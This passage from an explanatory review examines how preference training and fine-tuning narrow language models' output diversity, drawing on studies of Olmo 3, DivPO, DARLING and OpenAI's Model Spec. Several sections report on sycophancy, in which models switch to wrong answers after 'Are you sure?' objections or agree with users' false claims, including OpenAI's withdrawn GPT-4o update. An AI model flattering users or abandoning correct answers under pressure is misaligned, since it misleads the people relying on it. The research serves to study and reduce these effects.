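This is good evidence that RLHF with human ratings can reduce variety, but the raters' tastes may not explain all of the loss. When Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the chosen summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. Raising β also made the RLHF model's summaries of the same post less varied. The formula in the first section predicts the opposite, because a larger β should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Some of the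 loss may therefore come from how PPO trains the model.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between RLHF and SFT in early tests on general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, work poorly on long answers. They also didn't compare RLHF with the base model, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

Later studies disagree about which stage matters most. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers meant the same thing. That share was 0% for a base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO, and the study attributes the increase mainly to DPO. But the share was 28.5% for the finished Qwen3-14B and only 0.5% for Tülu 3, which had also gone through DPO. Model families differed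 by much more than any stage changed the share in the first comparison.

Studies may also disagree because they measure different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in a model's next-word predictions from variety in its complete answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

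The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its Olmo 3 models, along with versions saved from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a behaviour appears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

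All the versions came from the same base model. The Think models reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
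|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the different losses from SFT to the training data. Think's roughly 2.3 million training examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The comparison is complicated because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model. This SFT stage raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Its broader examples may have restored some variety, but the model also had a second round of SFT, and the study can't separate the two effects. DPO's small effect on Think doesn't show that DPO is harmless, since Think had already lost most of its variety before DPO.

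The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers much more alike. But these models learned from rewards for things like correct maths, working code and following instructions, not from human ratings. They also improved much less than Think, and a model that changes little will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got 50 to 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

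Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not bring the variety back, although it lowered their accuracy on hard tasks. On story prompts, Think told more similar stories in more varied language, with its score for variety of meaning falling from 0.54 to 0.20 and its score for variety of wording rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer?

Some loss of variety is just improvement. If a base model solves a maths problem half the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails, eliminating the mistakes will make its answers more alike without removing any correct method.

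To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, 83% of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 57 to 64% for maths, 38% for one programming test and under 10% for another. Even in programming, Think's correct programs were more alike in structure than the base model's, so the split between the two effects depends on what counts as a different solution.

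Variety among correct answers is useful when a user asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This method works best when the attempts don't all share the same mistake. On an algebra test, an RL-Zero model and a Think model answering without reasoning both got about 49% right on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

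The finished models lost much of the base model's variety when writing stories, which have no correct answer. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. Yet a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may favor polished, familiar prose, and a base model is easy to beat because it isn't trained to follow a writing request. Still, someone who wants a single story is probably better off with the finished model. The loss of variety matters more to someone who asks for ten stories, or to readers who see stories from thousands of users.

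### Fine-tuning can add variety too

If SFT on two models' answers narrows a model's range of answers, SFT on many people's answers might widen it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If people split evenly between two options, their collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A model that picks one option 80% of the time and the other 20% has a collision probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, or 1.36 times the human level.

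In their September 2026 paper, Skobelev, Fithian and Han had four small Gemma and Qwen models answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. They then fine-tuned all four models on people's real answers. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

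A little fine-tuning could make answers less varied. The fourth model's collision probability began close to the human level, but on one survey it rose to 2.2 times that level before recovering with more data.

Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models' solutions to programming problems varied more than people's, while both Gemma models' solutions varied less. Fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variation.

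The paper explains why SFT has no built-in direction. A model with too little data still partly reflects its starting point, so one that initially spreads its guesses too widely can remain too varied. With enough data, the error has to shrink:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

C is the collision probability. Ordinary SFT reduces the KL divergence on the right. If that divergence falls to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

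SFT therefore teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its examples, if there are enough of them. A survey provides hundreds of people's answers to the same question, but a chat dataset often has just one answer per prompt. If the same few models wrote most of those answers, the dataset contains little human variety to reproduce.

### The lighthouse keeper named Elias

Models from different companies often tell similar stories, and *Artificial Hivemind* found the same pattern in other open-ended answers. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker". About half had a lighthouse.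 The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent English novels.

Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data to find where the words came from. The words were rare in the web text used to train the base model, and only about 4% of the 78,958 stories used in later training contained any of them. The share was 3% in the SFT data, 8% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

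The rise across the stages doesn't show that preferences caused it, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answer in each DPO pair. If the losing stories had just as many lighthouses, DPO would not have directly trained the model to favour lighthouses. Most of the lighthouse-type stories were in the SFT data, because it contained far more stories overall. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steered the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, but they did not test this.

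The particular names in the training data can't fully explain why models reuse character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When their prompts banned a model's usual names, the model began to overuse other names. Turning on reasoning made no difference. The models seem to have a general tendency to repeat their choices, so removing every Elias from the training data might only lead them to overuse another name.

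Such habits could spread between companies that train on each other's output or use the same public datasets. Olmo learned from models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so it could have picked up their habits without any new human ratings. It is harder to trace where the commercial models got their habits because their training data isn't public.

Chat templates, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer should begin, may also contribute. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yun and colleagues found that templates reduce diversity. janus had noticed something similar in text-davinci-002. The model produced fairly evenly distributed random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, but this worked much less well when the same code appeared in a chat. The template probably triggers whatever style the model learned for answering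 users, regardless of which training stage taught it.

### Who chose Olmo's winning answers?

The Olmo models went through preference training, but people chose few, if any, of the preferred answers. According to the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers made 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer to each prompt, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Nobody compared the two, because the developers assumed that the larger model's answer would usually be better. Training Olmo to imitate more of Qwen3-32B's answers had made it worse, but training it on the contrast between good and bad answers improved it.

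Instruct used about 260,000 pairs. Roughly 125,000 came from the same two Qwen models. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from the output of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were synthetic conversations. People wrote many of the prompts, some of which came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but a prompt contains no information about which answer is better.

Human raters therefore didn't directly cause the 23-point loss of diversity during Instruct's DPO. They might have influenced it indirectly, since OpenAI trains its models partly on human feedback and GPT-4.1 may have passed on some of what it learned. But the loss shows that preference training can narrow a model even when no person expressed a preference, which fits the theory that the training objective itself favours a narrow range of answers.

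Olmo may not be typical, since OpenAI used ChatGPT users' clicks in training as late as 2025. For companies that don't publish where their labels come from, the Olmo results show only that we can't infer from the term "preference training" that humans rated the outputs.

### Sycophancy that nobody asked for

The same pairs made Olmo more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" Olmo switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The later reinforcement learning made little difference.

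The preference pairs did not visibly reward agreement. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found no case of a model giving in to a mistaken objection.

The cause seems to be the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. If one model, C, writes all the winners and another, R, writes all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is

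r(y) = ln[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the two models' probabilities of giving answer y. This reward is positive for anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not it is desirable. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so this formula would give the habit a reward of about ln 22.5 = 3.1. Although the pairs contain no examples of it, the student apparently picks it up from subtler differences between the two models' answers.

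Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were marked as preferred. The trained model then gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The ratio between the two writers' rates of sycophancy predicted about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples did not help, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the data.

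Human raters could cause the same problem even if they don't prefer agreement. Larger models tended to give in more often in this test, so raters who consistently chose the larger model's answers because they were better written might also pass on its sycophancy. Blank and colleagues did not test human labels, and they trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3's developers used an LLM judge to choose among answers from many models, and Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Such differences may help explain why Yang and colleagues found little overall change after SFT. They averaged results across Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and a rise in one model can cancel out a fall in another.

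### Which traits are best tied to ratings?

The evidence that ratings cause a trait is strongest when people favour the trait, reward models learn to score it higher, and training on those rewards makes it more common. Length and formatting come closest to meeting all three conditions. However, reward models exaggerated the preference for length, so raters are only partly to blame for very long answers.

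The link between ratings and confident wording is less certain than the link between ratings and length, because no experiment has traced raters' slight dislike of phrases such as "I think" from their labels to a trained model while holding everything else fixed.

Sycophancy is third. Ratings can cause it, but some models are already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and Olmo became much more sycophantic without human labels or any visible preference for agreement.

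The pull towards typical answers comes fourth. Kirk and colleagues showed that RLHF with human comparisons can reduce variety. But raters' measured preference for familiar text is too small to explain a severe collapse unless optimisation is strong, and supervised fine-tuning on two models' answers removed most of the variety in Olmo's Think models.

Non-committal answers have the weakest link to ratings, because example answers and company policy could explain much of the habit even if raters didn't prefer it.

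## Can models be trained on ratings without being pushed toward the average?

Earlier sections described remedies for individual habits, such as penalizing a model for agreement, correcting a reward model's bias against hedges, or using MARA to reward good answers for being unlikely. Other methods keep human judgments but change how they are used in training.

### Picking unusual winners

Developers often make preference pairs by drawing many answers from a model, then using the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DivPO that changes only how to choose the pair.

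Suppose a reward model's scores for one prompt run from 2 to 10, and the developer sets a tolerance of 25% of that range. The developer picks the most unusual answer that scores at least 8 as the winner and the most common answer that scores 4 or less as the loser, then trains the model on the pair as in ordinary DPO. "Unusual" can mean that the model gave the answer a low probability, that its words are rare among the other answers, or that an LLM judged it the most different.

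In one test, a small Llama model had to invent a random person's first name, city and job 10,000 times. Distinct values made up 8.5% of its valid answers after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, when both methods trained on fresh answers at every step. That is more than a sixfold increase, and the paper's figure of "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points. However, a simple format check decided which answers were good enough, so the reward model's scores played no part in choosing the pairs.

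When the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, DivPO's lists at a tolerance of 30% were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then expanded each list into a one-paragraph story. Much of the variety in the lists was lost in the stories. Those based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more unique words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

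Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all the pairs but gave some more weight. They used stories from a Reddit forum where several people answer the same writing prompt, and treated readers' upvotes as ratings. The loss for each pair becomes

δ × (ordinary DPO loss)

where δ measures how far the winning story is, on average, from the other stories for its prompt. The researchers rescaled δ so that its average is 1 and the most typical story gets 0. A winner with δ = 2 therefore counts twice as much as an average one, and the most typical story teaches the model nothing when it wins.

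In a blind comparison of sets of four stories, judges found the new model's set more diverse than ordinary DPO's 62% of the time and less diverse 26% of the time. They also preferred its best story slightly more often, though chance could explain that difference. The judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so they couldn't assess the prose. The method needs several rated answers per prompt. With only four, quality fell, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

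### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning with a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels identifies which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

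Suppose four jokes about programming all have a quality score of 9, but two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 9 × 2/3 = 6. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, so they keep their 9. Repeating a good joke therefore lowers the model's reward, unlike in ordinary training.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o, and the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which tests variety.

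| | Llama 8B: win rate | Llama 8B: distinct answers | Llama 70B: win rate | Llama 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved both quality and variety, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds more good ones. But one of the paper's examples shows that it did not stop the model from giving unwanted explanations. A user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets and tells the model not to explain its thinking. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long explanation.

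Researchers have tried several variations on preference training. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds novelty and surprise to the DPO loss. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use a measure that is high when a set of answers is both good and varied. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) mentions versions of DPO that can record a tie between two similarly good answers, so training doesn't have to exaggerate an arbitrary choice between them.

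All these methods offset the training objective's pull towards a few high-scoring answers. Like MARA, they only partly offset typicality bias, because an unusual answer must still score well enough to count as good. They also increase only the kind of variety that the developer measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training meant to preserve diversity. For example, ten stories could have different heroes and settings but all end in a reconciliation.

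### Preserving variety before the ratings

If supervised fine-tuning has already removed variety from a model's outputs, as it did in Olmo's Think models, no choice of preference pairs can protect that variety. Two methods therefore change the training that comes before preference tuning.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on task descriptions, each followed by many valid answers in random order, such as one person's replies to a survey or a set of poems in the same form. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description. For the first answer, it has only the description to use, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones as evidence of what this person or source tends to write.

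The researchers tested Spectrum Tuning on 22 tasks with many correct answers, drawing 100 outputs for each. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, their models gave an average of 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions and 5.8 for the base models. The base models produced varied outputs but mostly failed to do the task. When the prompt also included three examples, the base models reached 44.2, close to Spectrum Tuning's 49.2. Much of the gain therefore came from teaching the model to follow a description without losing the variety it already had.

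However, Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good assistant. Its models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests, and they often failed to meet requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues say the two aims may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) describes a method that separates choosing what to write about from writing it. An LLM tags each passage of the web text used to train the base model with its topic, setting, characters and so on, and the base model learns to write the tags and then the passage. During fine-tuning, the example answers carry tags too, but the developer leaves the tags out of the loss, so the model learns how to answer from the examples while its choice of subject still comes mostly from the much broader web text. When a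 user asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to match.

The researchers measured variety as entropy, which is higher when stories differ more in things like genre, place and main character. For the largest model, entropy was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after fine-tuning with tags. Tags therefore cut the loss of entropy from 1.68 to 0.26, or about 85%. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost unchanged. Models lost most of the benefit if they had learned without tags at the start or skipped the tags when answering.

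A developer can't easily add this to an existing model, because the tags have to be in the original training text. Springer and colleagues also stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Later training on ratings could narrow the tags again unless the developer also protected them during that stage.

### Remembering who gave each rating

Ordinary preference training mixes everyone's ratings together. An alternative is to label each rating with the rater's ID. The reward model then predicts what a particular rater would choose, and the language model learns to write for that rater when their ID is in the prompt.

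The developer can also name an invented rater in the prompt. Suppose 100 raters each picked a random number from 1 to 10, and the model has memorised all their picks. If the prompt names rater 101, the model has no pick to recall, so its best prediction is a spread over the whole range. In the restaurant example, a perfectly trained model given a newly invented rater for each request would write 40% blunt, 40% florid and 20% neutral reviews, instead of almost always neutral ones.

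Modeling each rater separately avoids averaging their preferences, but it needs many consistent ratings from each person. If a rater clicks carelessly, the model will learn the carelessness as a preference. Spectrum Tuning offers some indirect evidence, since much of its data groups answers by person. One test was to predict which answer a particular Chatbot Arena visitor would choose, given a few of that visitor's earlier choices. The three Spectrum-tuned models were right 39%, 51% and 39% of the time, compared with 38%, 52% and 36% for their base models. A few votes don't seem to reveal much about a person's taste.

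Labels reproduce whatever mix of tastes the raters had. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, instead let the developer specify the mix, q, and add a second penalty to the usual objective:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is how often the model expresses each perspective, and λ sets how much departing from the target costs. The best policy has

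p ∝ p_RLHF^(1−a) × q^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

and p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary training would give. If the target for restaurant reviews is 40–40–20 and β = 0.1, the neutral share falls from 97% to 73% at λ = 0.1 and to 29% at λ = 0.9. Within each style, the reward still decides which reviews are best, so the developer doesn't have to accept worse writing to get more kinds of it.

In practice, one LLM identifies which prompts call for a mix of answers, and another classifies the answers. A preliminary test on two pairs of cultural values moved the model closer to its target mix. Somebody still has to choose that target, and it is much harder to agree on a fair mix of views on abortion than on a fair mix of restaurant reviews.

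Researchers have tested most of these methods only on small models:

| Method | What it counteracts | Largest model tested, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Training that favours a few high-scoring answers | 8 billion |
| Weighted DPO (Chung and colleagues) | The same, plus typical winners | 8 billion |
| DARLING | Repetition during reinforcement learning | 70 billion |
| Spectrum Tuning | Learning only one answer per prompt | 14 billion |
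| Training with tags (Springer and colleagues) | Narrow example answers | 2.5 billion |
| Target mix (Dierking and colleagues) | A majority view taking over | 8 billion |

Even the 70-billion-parameter model dates from 2024. Meta researchers worked on DivPO and DARLING, and Apple researchers worked on training with tags, but none of these papers describes a commercial assistant trained with its method.

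### Does fitting each user increase agreement?

If people want different things, a developer could fit a personalised reward model to each person's ratings. But some people's ratings may favour agreement, and a reward model fitted to those ratings could favour it too.

Suppose half of users choose answers that agree with their false claims over corrections 70% of the time, and the other half choose corrections 70% of the time. Their pooled ratings split evenly, so a model that agreed with false claims 20% of the time before training would still do so afterward. If each group had its own reward model, with β = 0.1, agreement would rise above 99% for the users who like it and fall almost to zero for the others, so the people most likely to be misled would get the most misleading model. Pooling hides minority tastes, but it also lets other people's ratings offset a user's taste for flattery.

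The available evidence concerns models that receive information about the user in the prompt, which is how many assistants personalise their answers. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot, then asked five models for personal advice with and without this material. A short profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so personalisation doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

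Some users are right, so more agreement isn't always worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only agreement that the facts or the situation didn't justify. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile just before the question raised unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from having a conversation with anyone, rather than from knowing what the user thinks.

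Letting users choose a personality, such as blunt or formal, seems safer because the choice needn't reveal their beliefs to the model. Cheng and colleagues were able to vary an answer's tone without changing whether it agreed with the user, but tone and agreement may be harder to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm made some of them less accurate and more sycophantic.

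A choice of personalities also requires a model that can still adopt them. When Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual freedom over duty to the group, the models gradually stopped giving the other side's answer even when told to. Often they could no longer identify that answer. A little extra training in identifying both sides' answers raised a Llama model's success rate from near zero to over 90%, without much changing its default answers. The original training data was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary ratings would probably do less damage.

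### Asking raters differently, or replacing them

How developers collect ratings may affect how much those ratings favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM grade how much the answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating.

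| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Arena's voters often rewarded validation where it was least deserved, while the five-country panel behind Community Alignment slightly penalised it. This may be because Arena visitors choose what they like, while the panel was part of a study of values. But the prompts and answers also differed, and 70% of the panel's pairs were ties, which limited how large a gap could appear.

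A developer can also replace human raters with an LLM that follows written instructions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, and a model then uses those principles to choose the better answer in each pair. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a wider shift from human raters to LLM judges, partly because LLM judges are more consistent. Written standards can remove the pressure to please a particular user, and a rubric can reward a specific answer over a vague one. They don't by themselves stop training from concentrating on whichever answer scores highest.

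Rubrics can also increase the sycophancy they are meant to reduce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead a judge to favour sycophancy and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised these values and on matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, unjustified agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. The effect is modest, given that the researchers were looking for the worst cases.

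Judges seem to share many of the raters' preferences. Song lists a preference for long answers, for whichever answer comes first and for text from the judge's own model family. Developers can reduce these biases by adjusting for length, swapping the order of the answers and using judges from other families. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had different biases from people's, so they hadn't simply copied human preferences. They may have learned an exaggerated version of those preferences from their own preference training, or learned the same biases from web text. Comparing one judge before and after it was trained on human ratings would help to distinguish these explanations.

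Written principles are already in commercial use at OpenAI, but they didn't prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

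## Is the agreeable, average style intended or a by-product of training?

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anyone can compare how the company wants its models to answer with how they do answer. That comparison helps to distinguish between three explanations of the agreeable, average style. Developers may want it because it suits a product that very many people use. Training may have exaggerated tastes that neither raters nor developers hold strongly. Or users and competition may reward the style so reliably that it persists even where developers dislike it.

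### The case that developers wanted it

A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users rarely knows who is asking. A blunt opinion that pleases one user can offend another, who may post it online with the company's name attached. A polite, thorough and cautious default is reasonable for such a product, even if few people would choose it for themselves.

OpenAI wrote down much of that default, so several common complaints about ChatGPT describe behavior the company specified. In the first draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) listed "Reflect well on OpenAI" as one of three basic objectives. By default, the model was to use a chatty style with formatting in conversation, give thorough and detailed answers, have no personal opinions, and "inform, not influence". On medical, legal and financial questions, it was to explain that it couldn't give professional advice and recommend someone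 who could.

These instructions may also have shaped the ratings. OpenAI planned to give the Spec to the people who label data for RLHF, and parts of the draft came from documents it had already used for that purpose. A rater who chose the more thorough answer may have been following instructions, so the labels don't always reflect what raters themselves prefer.

Later versions kept a cautious tone. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to sound like a colleague by default, and to be polite enough that a user could show its answers to a teacher or doctor. When a user in one of the Spec's examples asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the approved answer gives the advantages of each and recommends neither. When another user asks whether to break up with someone, the approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", and OpenAI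 marks "Honestly? Yes." as a violation. OpenAI therefore deliberately discouraged the model from choosing for the user in some everyday matters as well as political ones.

OpenAI also argued in 2024 that setting defaults is practical, because a model can't easily work out the best style from general principles each time and users benefit when its behaviour stays stable.

### The case that training exaggerated it

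The Spec also prohibits some of the habits people complain about. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* describes a February 2025 revision in which OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Two months later, the company released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for sycophancy. Because OpenAI had just written a rule against sycophancy, it's hard to argue that the company intended it.

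As earlier sections explained, this can happen because strong optimisation turns a slight preference into a near-universal habit, and because reward models give high scores to some things that people dislike, such as padding. Shapira and colleagues add that where to look for the fault depends on the source of the reward. If a program checks the answers and still gives wrong ones a high reward, somebody specified the check badly. If the reward comes from people's comparisons, a bias in it may accurately reflect the raters' choices. Every part of the system can then work as designed and still produce a model that its developers don't want.

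A model can therefore be optimal for the training objective without behaving as the developers who chose that objective wanted. Developers use ratings as a stand-in for answer quality because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In the earlier example, raters preferred agreement with a false claim by 55 to 45, and training at β = 0.1 raised agreement from 20% to 65%. The resulting model is optimal because no other model scores higher on reward minus the KL penalty. But in the Spec, OpenAI asks that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question, so the developer wanted no agreement with false claims at all.

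A good objection to calling the style a by-product is that a company has accepted a side effect if it knows about it, could reduce it and releases the model anyway, whatever its published principles are. Researchers have written about length bias and sycophancy since at least 2023. However, companies also accept faults that they can't yet fix or that they consider minor, so releasing a model is weak evidence that they wanted its faults.

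OpenAI's tests confirm that its models depart from its written intentions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 prompts that covered every part of the Model Spec dealing with text conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that followed the Spec |
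|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best model failed on 11% of prompts, and it was also the grader, which may have helped its score. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often users ask such things. Some of the improvement also reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. The post gives no separate figure for sycophancy.

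### The case that nobody chose it

Competition could preserve the style even if every developer disliked it. Suppose two companies split a market evenly, and a company gains five percentage points of market share by making its chatbot more agreeable than its rival's. Both companies dislike flattery, and each would give up three points to avoid selling it. Becoming agreeable gains a company five points if its rival stays frank, and prevents a five-point loss if its rival is already agreeable. Five points matter more to each company than avoiding flattery, so each does better by becoming agreeable, whatever the other does. Once both have done so, they split the market evenly again, but both sell a product they dislike.

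Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises only if flattery gains a company more market share than it would be willing to give up to avoid flattering users. Nobody has published a measurement of that gain, but several findings suggest it isn't zero. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, and users seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update when the company tested it. Chatbot rankings based on votes add to the pressure, because a developer can advertise a high position.

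OpenAI expects market forces to discipline other companies in a similar way, and it sells in the same kind of market as they do. In the October 2025 Spec, it gives businesses that build on its models wide freedom to restrict them, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market".

The pressure to be agreeable probably varies with the customer. A company that pays for working code can test it, and flattery doesn't change the results, but a person who wants advice about a quarrel has no such test and so relies more on how the answer feels.

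### When GPT-4o disappeared

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. According to the launch announcement, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes make users less satisfied.

Many users protested. Some found GPT-5 cold, and some wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. He promised to make GPT-5 warmer, but not as annoying to most users as GPT-4o, and concluded that people needed more control over a model's personality. OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier by adding small touches such as "Good question", and reported that sycophancy had not risen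 in its internal tests.

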